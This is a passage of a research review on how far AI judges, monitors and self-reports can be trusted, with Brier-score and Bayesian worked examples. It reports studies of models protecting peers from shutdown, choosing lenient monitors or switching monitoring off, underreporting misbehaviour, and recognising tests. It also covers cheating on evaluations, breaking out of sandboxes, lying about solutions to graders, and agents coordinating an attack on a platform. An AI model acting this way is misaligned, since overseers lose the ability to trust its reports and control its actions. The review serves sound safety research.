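The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers did not claim to know why models did this. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes them as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters to a developer who uses one AI to check another, because a second AI judge would be a poor safeguard against the first one's bias if AIs sided with one another against people.

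A separate team has since repeated part of the study with five of the models. For four of them, it also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of cooperation the same. The team found no significant difference between protecting an AI and protecting a person.

This counts against solidarity among AIs as the main explanation, because models acting on solidarity would protect the AI more. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better. The comparison could still have missed a modest preference for AIs, because the team ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship only 50 times in its replication. With samples of that size, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 percentage points before the gap can be distinguished from chance.

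The replication confirmed that models protect trusted peers more than uncooperative ones in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again, they also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this protection. In the scenarios about copying weights, it made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

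Equal concern for humans and AIs doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it means the same problem could arise when an AI grades a person's work. A judge might also become stricter if its instructions described the people an unsafe model might hurt, since it would then have reason to be concerned for them too.

### Letting a model choose who watches it

In the other experiments, judges grade someone else's work, whereas *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines how models report their own misbehaviour when they can choose who receives the report. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 150 tasks that tempted them to misbehave. In some, the prompt contained a hint or a supposedly leaked answer to a maths or science question. In others, a user asked for advice and the model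 had access to personal details such as the user's age. The model could report to an AI monitor or a human one, and could switch either off.

When reporting was optional, the models made only about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. Requiring them to use the monitoring tools at least once raised the figure to 87, and linking their evaluation to tool use raised it to 147. These counts include reports of harmless behaviour, so even the figure of 16 may overstate how much real misbehaviour the models disclosed.

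No model reported any misbehaviour as highly severe under any condition, so a developer who had people read only the reports marked "high" would have missed every case. The models did report 478 cases that the researchers' judge rated as medium or high in severity, but they labelled 474 of them low.

A model, GPT-5, decided which cases warranted a report and how severe they were. If a fifth of the cases it flagged were harmless, and none of those were reported, the reporting rate would be 20% rather than 16%. In the advice tasks, the models were told that bias meant letting a personal attribute affect the answer without a good reason, but GPT-5 was told to check only whether the attribute had affected the answer. A model that took a 68-year-old's age into account in financial advice could reasonably report nothing under its instructions.

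Timing may also explain some of the low severity ratings. The instructions defined low severity as misbehaviour that had not affected the final output. A model that reported halfway through a task had not yet produced its final output, while GPT-5 read the whole session.

Golchin and Wetter interpret the low reporting rate as unwillingness to report, because these models are good at using tools. But reporting a mistake also requires noticing it, and in Theron's experiment, small models' confidence rarely fell when their reasoning went wrong. A model that followed a misleading hint may not have detected its error. The 16% probably reflects both failures to notice and failures to report, in unknown proportions.

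When the models had to use a monitoring tool, or had an incentive to, most of them strongly preferred the AI monitor to the human one. Golchin and Wetter then offered a choice between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, with descriptions that were identical apart from the names. Models mostly chose the AI or the junior human, seldom the senior one and almost never the lead. The researchers conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor.

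The models' preference among the human monitors fits that conclusion, but it also has an innocent explanation. People usually take minor problems to junior colleagues, and the models described nearly all their misbehaviour as minor. The models said they chose the AI monitor because it was more efficient and less of a burden on people. Golchin and Wetter dismiss these reasons as invented because the tool descriptions didn't mention them, but a model could know from its training that human attention is scarce. A better test would be to tell the models that the AI monitor was the strictest of the four. If they still chose it, leniency could not be the reason.

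Two of the models also switched monitoring off fairly often. In a condition that rewarded tool use but blocked the first two calls to the model's first choice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs when it had one AI and one human monitor. gpt-oss-120b did so in 20% to 24% of runs, and the other two models in at most 3%. Some of this may be evasion, but switching a monitor off also counted as using a tool, so a model with nothing to report could earn the reward that way without making a false confession.

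### Competing explanations

Self-interest fits the monitor experiment best, because a model looks better if it plays down its own misbehaviour. It explains little about the stakes experiment, where the judges had nothing to gain and the strongest effects were on replies that other models had written. Qwen2.5-72B did write the good answers, but on WildGuard it became slightly stricter towards them when the result had consequences. Self-interest also doesn't explain why a model would protect a human colleague's job.

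Models could instead have learned a general kindness from human writing or from training that discourages harm. This best explains the peer experiments, in which models treated humans and AIs similarly and protected cooperative partners more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed on its peer's behalf. But a kind judge should be most lenient when the graded model faces permanent shutdown, and the judges in the stakes experiment were not most lenient in that case.

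Gupta and colleagues favour conflict avoidance as an explanation, which does not require the judge to care about anyone. It would explain leniency in all three of their conditions, but not the harsher verdicts on refusals. It also fits poorly with Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections, since arguing with the user creates conflict.

AI judges are often lenient even when nobody mentions stakes. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on faulty programs written by school pupils. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) found that the most common mistake for every judge it tested was accepting an unfinished computer task as complete. These results could reflect a habit of agreeing or a lack of skill, because a judge that fails to find a flaw will usually approve the work. A developer therefore needs to know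 how lenient a judge is in neutral conditions before attributing its leniency to the stakes.

High stakes can also improve a model's decisions. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models behaved appropriately in 93.7% of high-stakes cases and 83.4% of low-stakes ones. Several were more likely to disclose medical information when leaving it out would have serious consequences. The pattern reversed in some areas, but these results make it unlikely that high stakes generally make models more lenient. Models' behavior may depend more on who would be harmed than on how high the stakes are.

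The last explanation is role-play, in which a model may recognise an invented scenario and continue it like a story about one AI rescuing another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics suggested the models were imitating human protectiveness or had noticed they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. According to Kahn, Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use for real agents. That makes the laboratory software a less likely cause, but the scenario was still invented and the test did not involve grading.

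Even if role-play is the cause, the scores would still be unsafe to use, because a real company's files could prompt the same role-play. The results of the three kinds of experiment may well have different causes. Kindness is the most plausible cause of the inflated peer scores, while self-interest and failure to notice mistakes are both plausible causes of the missing self-reports. The small shift in the stakes experiment may be due only to the models' sensitivity to wording.

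A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty for a judge that grades single replies by leaving the consequences out of its instructions. This is much harder for a reviewer that needs wide access to do its job. For example, Claude Mythos 5 could see that the draft risk report it was reviewing was about Claude models, so removing a sentence from its instructions would not have hidden the stakes.

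## Can scoring and training make an honest estimate pay?

A developer that can't hide the stakes from a model can still try to reward the model for accuracy. Under scoring rules such as the Brier score, a model does best by giving its honest estimate, but only if the estimate affects nothing except the score. These rules can fail if the model also gains from sounding reassuring, if the estimate determines which safety measure the developer uses, or if the estimate changes the outcome it predicts. Each problem has partial remedies, some of which have serious drawbacks in safety work. Training models to confess has worked well in experiments, mostly on misbehaviour that the researchers had planted.

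### What an accuracy score rewards

Suppose a model believes that a safety measure will pass a test with probability p, and reports q. Its Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the measure passes and q² if it fails, so its expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report q affects only the first term, which is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.22 for a report of 0.8. Training a language model to reduce this loss pushes its reports towards p.

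Now suppose that reassuring answers also earn something, perhaps because the people who rate them prefer good news. If this side benefit is worth b times q, the model does best by minimising (q − p)² − bq, which gives:

best report = p + b/2

With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the best report is 0.8. The exaggeration costs 0.01 in accuracy and earns an extra 0.02.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that this shift is the same for every p, so a developer who knew b could subtract the shift. The correction stops working near the top of the scale, where good safety measures should be. With b = 0.2, the model does best by reporting 100% for every measure that works at least 90% of the time, so a measure that fails on 9% of tests gets the same report as one that never fails.

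The developer also has to find out what b is, since nobody sets it on purpose. Comparing reports with outcomes would reveal the exaggeration, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a report of 80% should have been 70%, a developer needs about 110 outcomes. If the report should have been 79%, the developer needs roughly 10,000.

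Real models' errors seem to vary in size rather than shift every estimate by the same amount. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models understated their harmful behaviour far more on one evaluation than on average. It is also unclear whether they understated it because admitting it could count against them. Asking models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, so that they didn't have to state an incriminating rate, raised the correlation with actual behaviour from almost zero to 0.22. But a list experiment, which asks only how many statements on a list are true so that the respondent never admits to a particular one, did not help where direct questions had failed.

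### A bar for approval

Developers rarely reward a model in proportion to how reassuring its estimate is. More often they approve a safety measure if the estimate is above some threshold and reject it otherwise, which gives the model a reason to report an estimate above the threshold. The economic theory of experts with a stake in the decision goes back to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), and Lovén and Tarkoma apply it to the oversight of AI.

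In their example, the developer wants to approve anything with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the model, in the same units as the Brier loss. The model will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get approval, because that adds up to 0.3² = 0.09 to its expected loss. If the developer sets the bar at 40%, the model gets everything with at least a 10% chance approved. If the developer sets the bar at 70%, the model gets only cases with at least a 40% chance approved, which are exactly the ones the developer wants. But the developer can't tell cases between 40% and 70% apart, because the model reports 70% for all of them.

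Safety measures usually have to meet a much higher standard, and raising the required report may then not be enough, because a report can't exceed 100%. Suppose the developer wants a 95% chance of success and approval is still worth 0.09. Even if the developer demands a report of 100%, the model will give one whenever the true chance is at least 70%. Keeping out measures with a true chance below 95% would require approval to be worth at most 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1/36 as much.

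A logarithmic score avoids this limit because it gives an infinite penalty to a model that reports 100% and is wrong. If approval is worth 0.09 on that score's scale, an approval threshold of about 99.7% admits only cases whose true chance is at least 95%. The developer still must know how much the model gains from approval compared with accuracy, and nobody can reliably measure this for a trained language model.

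### When the estimate decides what gets tested

A model with no interest in approval can still gain from a false estimate if the estimate determines which prediction the developer scores. Suppose measure A works with probability 0.5 and measure B with probability 0.1. The developer asks the model about both, uses whichever one the model rates more likely to work, and never learns whether the other would have worked.

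If the model honestly reports 0.5 for A, the developer uses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model instead reports 0.05 for A, the developer uses B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie about A is never scored because the developer doesn't use A. B fails nine times out of ten, as the model predicted, so the model's record looks excellent.

With yes-or-no outcomes, a model can lower its expected loss by steering the developer to the worse measure only if that measure is also the more predictable one. If one measure works 90% of the time and another 70%, honest estimates lead the developer to choose the first, which also gives the model the lower expected loss (0.09 rather than 0.21). But when the developer asks for more detailed predictions, a good measure can be harder to predict than a bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares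 a good option whose possible outcomes are all equally likely with a bad option whose outcome is certain. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest prediction for the bad option scores 1, while one for a good option with ten possible outcomes scores only 0.1.

Rewarding an expert for improving on an earlier estimate gives the expert another reason to steer the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. Current estimates give the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert believes the first figure should be 70% and the second is right. The expert can earn something only if the manager hires the first developer, and so gains by claiming that the second developer's chance is below 70%. An AI reviewer rewarded for correcting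 earlier safety estimates would have the same incentive to mislead.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), they showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee the right choice if a single expert predicts the results of each option and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Each known remedy drops one of these conditions.

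### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues give up always taking the best-looking option. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection and divides the score by that chance:

adjusted loss = (report − outcome)² / probability of choosing that measure

Suppose the developer uses the measure with the higher report 90% of the time and the other 10%. The division cancels these probabilities, so an honest model's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 whichever measure the developer favours. Reporting 0.05 for A raises the expected loss to 0.54.

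The drawback is that the developer must sometimes use the measure it believes is worse. Here, that would raise the share of attacks that get through from 50% to 54%. If the worse option were running an agent with no monitor, few developers would accept even a small chance of it, and Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random.

Making the bad choice less often creates other problems. If the developer uses B once in 1,000 decisions, it must multiply the loss on B by 1,000 each time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. They also mean that a model rarely gets feedback about B in training.

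A developer can often avoid this by testing both measures against the same attacks and scoring both predictions. The developer needs to choose between them at random only for questions that require real use to answer, such as how often a monitor would miss sabotage in a company's own code.

### Giving the model a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer drop the requirement to treat all outcomes alike. They show that a scoring rule gives an expert the right incentives if it works like a share in the decision-maker's success. For a yes-or-no outcome, one such rule amounts to a bonus for success minus the Brier loss:

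reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the measure the developer uses works and 0 if it fails. An honest model expects to score p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B, so it no longer gains by steering the developer towards a predictable failure. The developer also doesn't have to use B at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* similarly avoids random choice by asking one expert to recommend an action.

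But such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option. Suppose two measures have the same expected harm, one from frequent small breaches and the other from a slight chance of catastrophe. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the developer can't strictly reward the AI for revealing which is which without distorting its recommendation. This is a serious gap for safety work, because developers care a great deal about the chance of the worst outcome.

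The developer must also put a value on every outcome and observe what happened. If it rewards a model whenever nobody notices a breach, the model can get the reward by recommending a measure whose failures are hard to see. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when several experts advise, none should be able to gain from the project going badly. An AI that received more reward when a safety measure failed would have a reason to recommend a poor one.

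### Making two models compete

Hudson keeps the neutral score and the deterministic choice but adds a second predictor. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so neither gains by steering the developer towards a choice whose outcome is easy to predict, because that helps both equally.

In the example, suppose the developer uses the higher of the two reports on each measure. If both models understate A, either can switch to the honest 0.5, get A chosen, and outscore a rival that reported 0.05 by (0.5 − 0.05)² = 0.2025. Both models understating A is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the developer picks the option it would most prefer if it knew the truth. Hudson also reports that training on such a score removed previously learned manipulation in a toy environment.

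The central proof assumes that both models know the true probabilities. Two models with the same blind spot would agree on a wrong figure, and neither would lose by it. This is a risk because models from one family share many errors. Competition for accuracy also doesn't remove a benefit both models get from reassuring answers. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that if all the reporters exaggerate by the same amount, their reports look like honest reports about a better situation.

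### Estimates that change what they predict

Publishing an estimate can change the outcome it predicts. If a developer announces that a filter often fails, attackers may concentrate on it. The developer may also treat the estimate as a warning and repair the filter before anyone attacks. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction honest in this setting if it matches what the predictor expects after making it. They show that the prediction with the best expected score is generally not honest.

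For example, suppose that a filter's true failure rate is 22.5% plus a quarter of the model's announced estimate, because a higher estimate attracts more skilled attackers. An estimate of 30% would be honest, since the true rate would then be 22.5% + 7.5% = 30%, and the expected Brier loss would be 0.21. But the expected loss is lowest, at 0.205, when the model's estimate is 20%, which makes the true rate 27.5%. This estimate is 7.5 points too low, but it scores better because it makes failure rarer and so easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

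For yes-or-no predictions with limited influence on the outcome, scores can be designed so that the report with the best expected score is as close to honest as desired. This is provably impossible with three or more outcomes. So a developer might be able to do this for "will there be a breach this month?" but not for a forecast that divides breaches into minor, serious and catastrophic.

Whether a model predicts honestly also depends on how the developer trains it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeatedly retraining on observed outcomes, while treating those outcomes as given, leads to honest or nearly honest predictions. Hudson lists ways steering could still appear. For example, developers might keep whichever models score best, and so select those that happen to influence outcomes in ways that raise their scores.

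Even if an AI is honest, several different predictions can each come true, because the prediction can affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. In their model, a forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of 90% leads to a 90% chance. Both forecasts are honest, and the newspaper can't decide which one it should want from the accuracy score alone.

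People adapt to AI predictions, which can make the AI look more skilful than it is. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the task, although its prediction policy never changed. A developer that saw a similar rise in the accuracy of safety estimates would need to check whether the model had improved or people had started to act on its estimates.

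### Training models to confess

Confession training tries to stop models from gaining reward by giving reassuring answers. OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from task performance, so a model has no reason to deny cheating to keep its task reward. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that this led to a low rate of missed misbehaviour, but notes that the training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could make that work worse.

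Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler material to teach a model to confess. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange the model gave an answer, which was wrong half the time, and then said truthfully whether it had been right. They tested the model on four long tasks in which it had instructions to follow and keep secret, such as passing on a user's location while planning a day trip.

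Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, but afterwards it almost always admitted it. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Since it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases, it must have failed to admit about 3% or 4% of the hidden objectives.

The model disclosed less about the details. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three parts, and questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of these parts, depending on the task. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective.

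After the training, the model still carried out its secret instructions about as often as before. It admitted what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, and its success rates ranged from 45% to 100% across the tasks. At 45%, a developer that counted every admission as completed harm would overstate the harm more than twofold.

The model had been told not to confess, so part of the gain may have come from it becoming less obedient. After training, it followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. They caution that objectives a model acquires in training may be harder to elicit than instructions it can read.

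### A separate reviewer inside the model

Dietz and colleagues tested misbehaviour that came from training. Their model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to exploit invented quirks in a reward system, such as supposedly higher scores for answers that give countries' populations in brackets, and never to admit doing so. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights that are switched on only after the model answers, to review the answer, so training them can't affect the model's ordinary work.

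| Reviewer | Flagged tainted answers | Passed clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before the new training | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its trained reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama had no information about the invented quirks, so nearly half of the cases could be identified from the answers alone. The rise from 46.1% to 96.6% therefore measures what the reviewer's inside knowledge added more fairly than the rise from zero does. In many of its explanations, the reviewer also named specific quirks that an outsider could hardly have guessed.

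Half the test answers were tainted. If only 1% were, the reviewer's false alarms would outnumber its correct flags by almost five to one. In many cases, the reviewer also described the exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate in that context and passed the answer. A developer that counted only the verdicts would miss these honest reports.

An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer could also get it to pass a harmful answer. In tests with two other models, this took about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the reviewer's instructions stopped such attacks on the Qwen model for at least 50 attempts, but none of the wording changes the researchers tried protected the Gemma model.

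Self-reports are most useful when they reveal something the developer couldn't have found in the training data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this with models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow material. For a model trained on obvious lies, 420 of 500 self-reports correctly described the broader behaviour, while another method produced no correct descriptions. That method did better in a different setting, so success on one kind of hidden behaviour doesn't reliably predict success on another.

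### False confessions

A model can also confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B for four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including self-promotion and inventing citations. The model confessed to each trait on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. A 20% confession rate could therefore be normal for one model but a warning sign in another.

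*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the hidden trait and the wording of the question. One control model, which had no implanted trait, produced a specific and alarming confession about maximising engagement and data collection. The question largely determined the details of that confession. Developers who use confessions to estimate how often a safety measure fails therefore need to ask the same questions of a version of the model without the hidden trait, and treat its confession rate as the false-alarm rate.

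### Who decides what counts as honest?

All these incentives depend on someone supplying the right answer. If a judge supplies it, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability that the judge will find harm. The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. When 5% of replies are harmful, it will flag about 8.75% of all replies, so a model trained on its verdicts does best by predicting 8.75%. That model will look perfectly calibrated against the judge, and a model that predicts the true 5% will score worse.

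The same thing happens with confessions. If the judge recognises only 40% of subtle harm, it will mark a truthful confession to such harm as false 60% of the time. Training would then favour denial in the cases the judge can't catch on its own.

Li and colleagues found evidence that training a model on labels that contradict its beliefs damages its honesty, even when the labels are correct. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to say those answers were wrong, which was true, removed most of the benefit on the hidden-objective tasks. Training it to say they were right, as it apparently believed, restored much of the benefit. A more knowledgeable judge is therefore not always better for training honesty, because it may train the model to repeat verdicts the model can't reach on its own.

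Dietz and colleagues tried to deal with this by showing the AI that wrote the training reviews more than an outsider would see. It saw the model's answers under both a neutral prompt and one designed to encourage misbehaviour, and knew which was which. If it had seen only the finished answer, its reviews could have taught the model to imitate an outside reviewer. The researchers also tried to keep only cases in which the model was aware of its misbehaviour, though they couldn't directly check whether it was.

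The trained reviewers were generally good at reporting kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from their training, but they were very poor at reporting fabricated statistics unless they had trained on examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false, so it has no record of a falsehood to report.

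## What is a reassuring estimate worth if the model might be deceiving us?

None of these training methods guarantees honesty, so a developer who asks a model whether a filter is sound has to allow for a deliberate lie. A deceptive model trying to get a weak filter approved would give the same answer as an honest model that had checked a good one, so reassurance is weaker evidence than it looks. A warning keeps most of its value as evidence, because a model trying to get the filter approved has little reason to give one. How much to discount reassurance depends on how likely deception is. Recent models still seem poor at hiding anything long or complicated, but they have become much better at noticing when they are being tested, and tests supply most of the evidence about their honesty.

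### A worked example

Suppose 30% of safety measures of a certain kind are unsound, and an honest model reviews 1,000 of them. It reassures the developer about 90% of the sound measures (630) and, by mistake, 20% of the unsound ones (60). After a reassuring verdict, the chance that a measure is unsound is therefore 60/690, or about 9%, down from 30%. The model warns about the other 70 sound measures and 240 unsound ones, so after a warning the chance is about 77%.

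Now add a 20% chance that the model is a deceiver, which reassures 95% of the time whatever the truth. The chance of a reassuring verdict becomes:

for an unsound measure: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35

for a sound measure: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91

Bayes' rule then gives the risk after each verdict:

after reassurance: (0.3 × 0.35) / (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.91) ≈ 14%

after a warning: (0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.09) ≈ 76%

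A warning keeps almost all its value as evidence because this deceiver rarely warns. A warning lowers the chance that the model is a deceiver from 20% to about 4%, while reassurance raises it to about 26%. But the developer now gets a warning for 65% of unsound measures, down from 80%.

| Chance that the model is a deceiver | Risk after reassurance | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 77% |
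| 20% | 14% | 76% |
| 50% | 21% | 71% |
| 90% | 28% | 49% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

A reassuring estimate is worthless only if the model is certain to be deceiving us. If the chance of deception is 20%, the estimate still halves the risk, which may be enough for a minor filter but not when a developer needs the risk to be very low. Even if the model never made a mistake when honest, a 20% chance of deception would leave a risk of about 8%. For such a model's estimate alone to bring the risk down to 1%, the chance of deception would have to be below about 2.5%.

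Asking the model again helps less if it might be deceiving us, because a deceptive model has the same motive each time. If the model were certainly honest and its mistakes were independent, three reassuring reviews would leave a risk of about 0.5%. With a 20% chance of deception, they would leave a risk of about 9%.

Leniency without intent to deceive can do as much damage. If an honest model reassured the developer about 40% of unsound measures, perhaps because it knew what depended on its verdict, a risk of 16% would remain after its reassurance.

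### False warnings

The deceptive model in the example warns about sound and unsound measures at the same low rate. A cleverer one might warn about a measure that works to discredit it, for instance by telling the developer that an effective monitor raises too many false alarms. If it warned about half of the sound measures and only 5% of the unsound ones, the risk after a warning would fall from 76% to 61%. If it warned about every sound measure and no unsound ones, the risk would be about 49%.

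A deceiver might also give accurate warnings about measures it doesn't care about, to look candid. A developer who assumed that deceivers rarely warn would lower their estimate of the chance of deception to 4% after one such warning, and would then put the risk after the next reassurance at 10%. But if a deceiver warns about those measures as accurately as an honest model does, the warning should not have changed the developer's trust, and the risk after the next reassurance is still 14%. The same doubt applies to Claude's published criticisms of Anthropic's risk report, because either an honest reviewer or one building a reputation could have written them.

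Even so, a warning still deserves somewhat more weight than a reassurance, because it often gives the developer something specific to check. A developer who hears that a filter misses acrostics can try some acrostics. If the claim is false, the developer loses an afternoon and has reason to trust the model less. "No problems found" gives the developer nothing comparable to try. A vague warning has the same weakness, so it deserves less weight than a specific one.

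### Models that recognise tests

The example assumes that the developer knows how often honest models give false reassurance. In practice, the developer has to estimate such rates from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon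 wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 that comes closer to showing whether its behavior changes. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Reading internal activity is important because Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

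Awareness made some difference in 43% of transcripts, but the difference could be harmless. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such estimates are possible. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models.

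Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A developer who had asked only for the model's judgement would have received a correct answer that poorly predicted the model's behaviour.

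Later models have behaved better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain a drop like this. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains why newer models behaved better in the recreated incident. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox, at 3.3%, although awareness of being tested shaped its choices less often in the audits. That slightly favours training as the explanation, but the audits and the sandbox are different tests.

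### Accurate in a test, wrong in use

A small experiment shows how differently a model could behave in testing and in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. That line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it.

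Suppose a developer wanted to know how much the changes between the two versions had reduced cheating. With the line in the prompt, the rate fell from 53% to 7%, a reduction of 87%. Without it, the rate fell from 57% to 34%, a reduction of 40%. If a model had predicted an 87% reduction, it would look accurate in a test that included the line, because the prediction and the test both described behaviour under observation. But it would have overstated the reduction more than twofold for conditions like those without the line.

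peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single artificial task. The 34% isn't a rate for real use either, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line.

The experiment also showed how a model can mislead the person who checks the grades. When the grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. But the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code. If a developer labels cases by reading the model's descriptions of its work, such lies can lead to wrong labels in the ground truth.

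The same gap can affect a model that acts as a judge. If it could tell cases with known answers from live ones, it could grade the known cases honestly and lie about the rest. Its measured sensitivity might be 95% however often it lied in live use. Some models have already graded a peer accurately only when they believed people were watching.

### Interference with the test

A model can also distort an estimate by cheating on the test or tampering with it. In July 2026, AISI reported on its tests of five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI also describes a test that was impossible to solve because someone had accidentally misconfigured it. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach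 AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

OpenAI had a much larger incident in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over multiple days and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). OpenAI says agents also altered evaluation settings during the incident.

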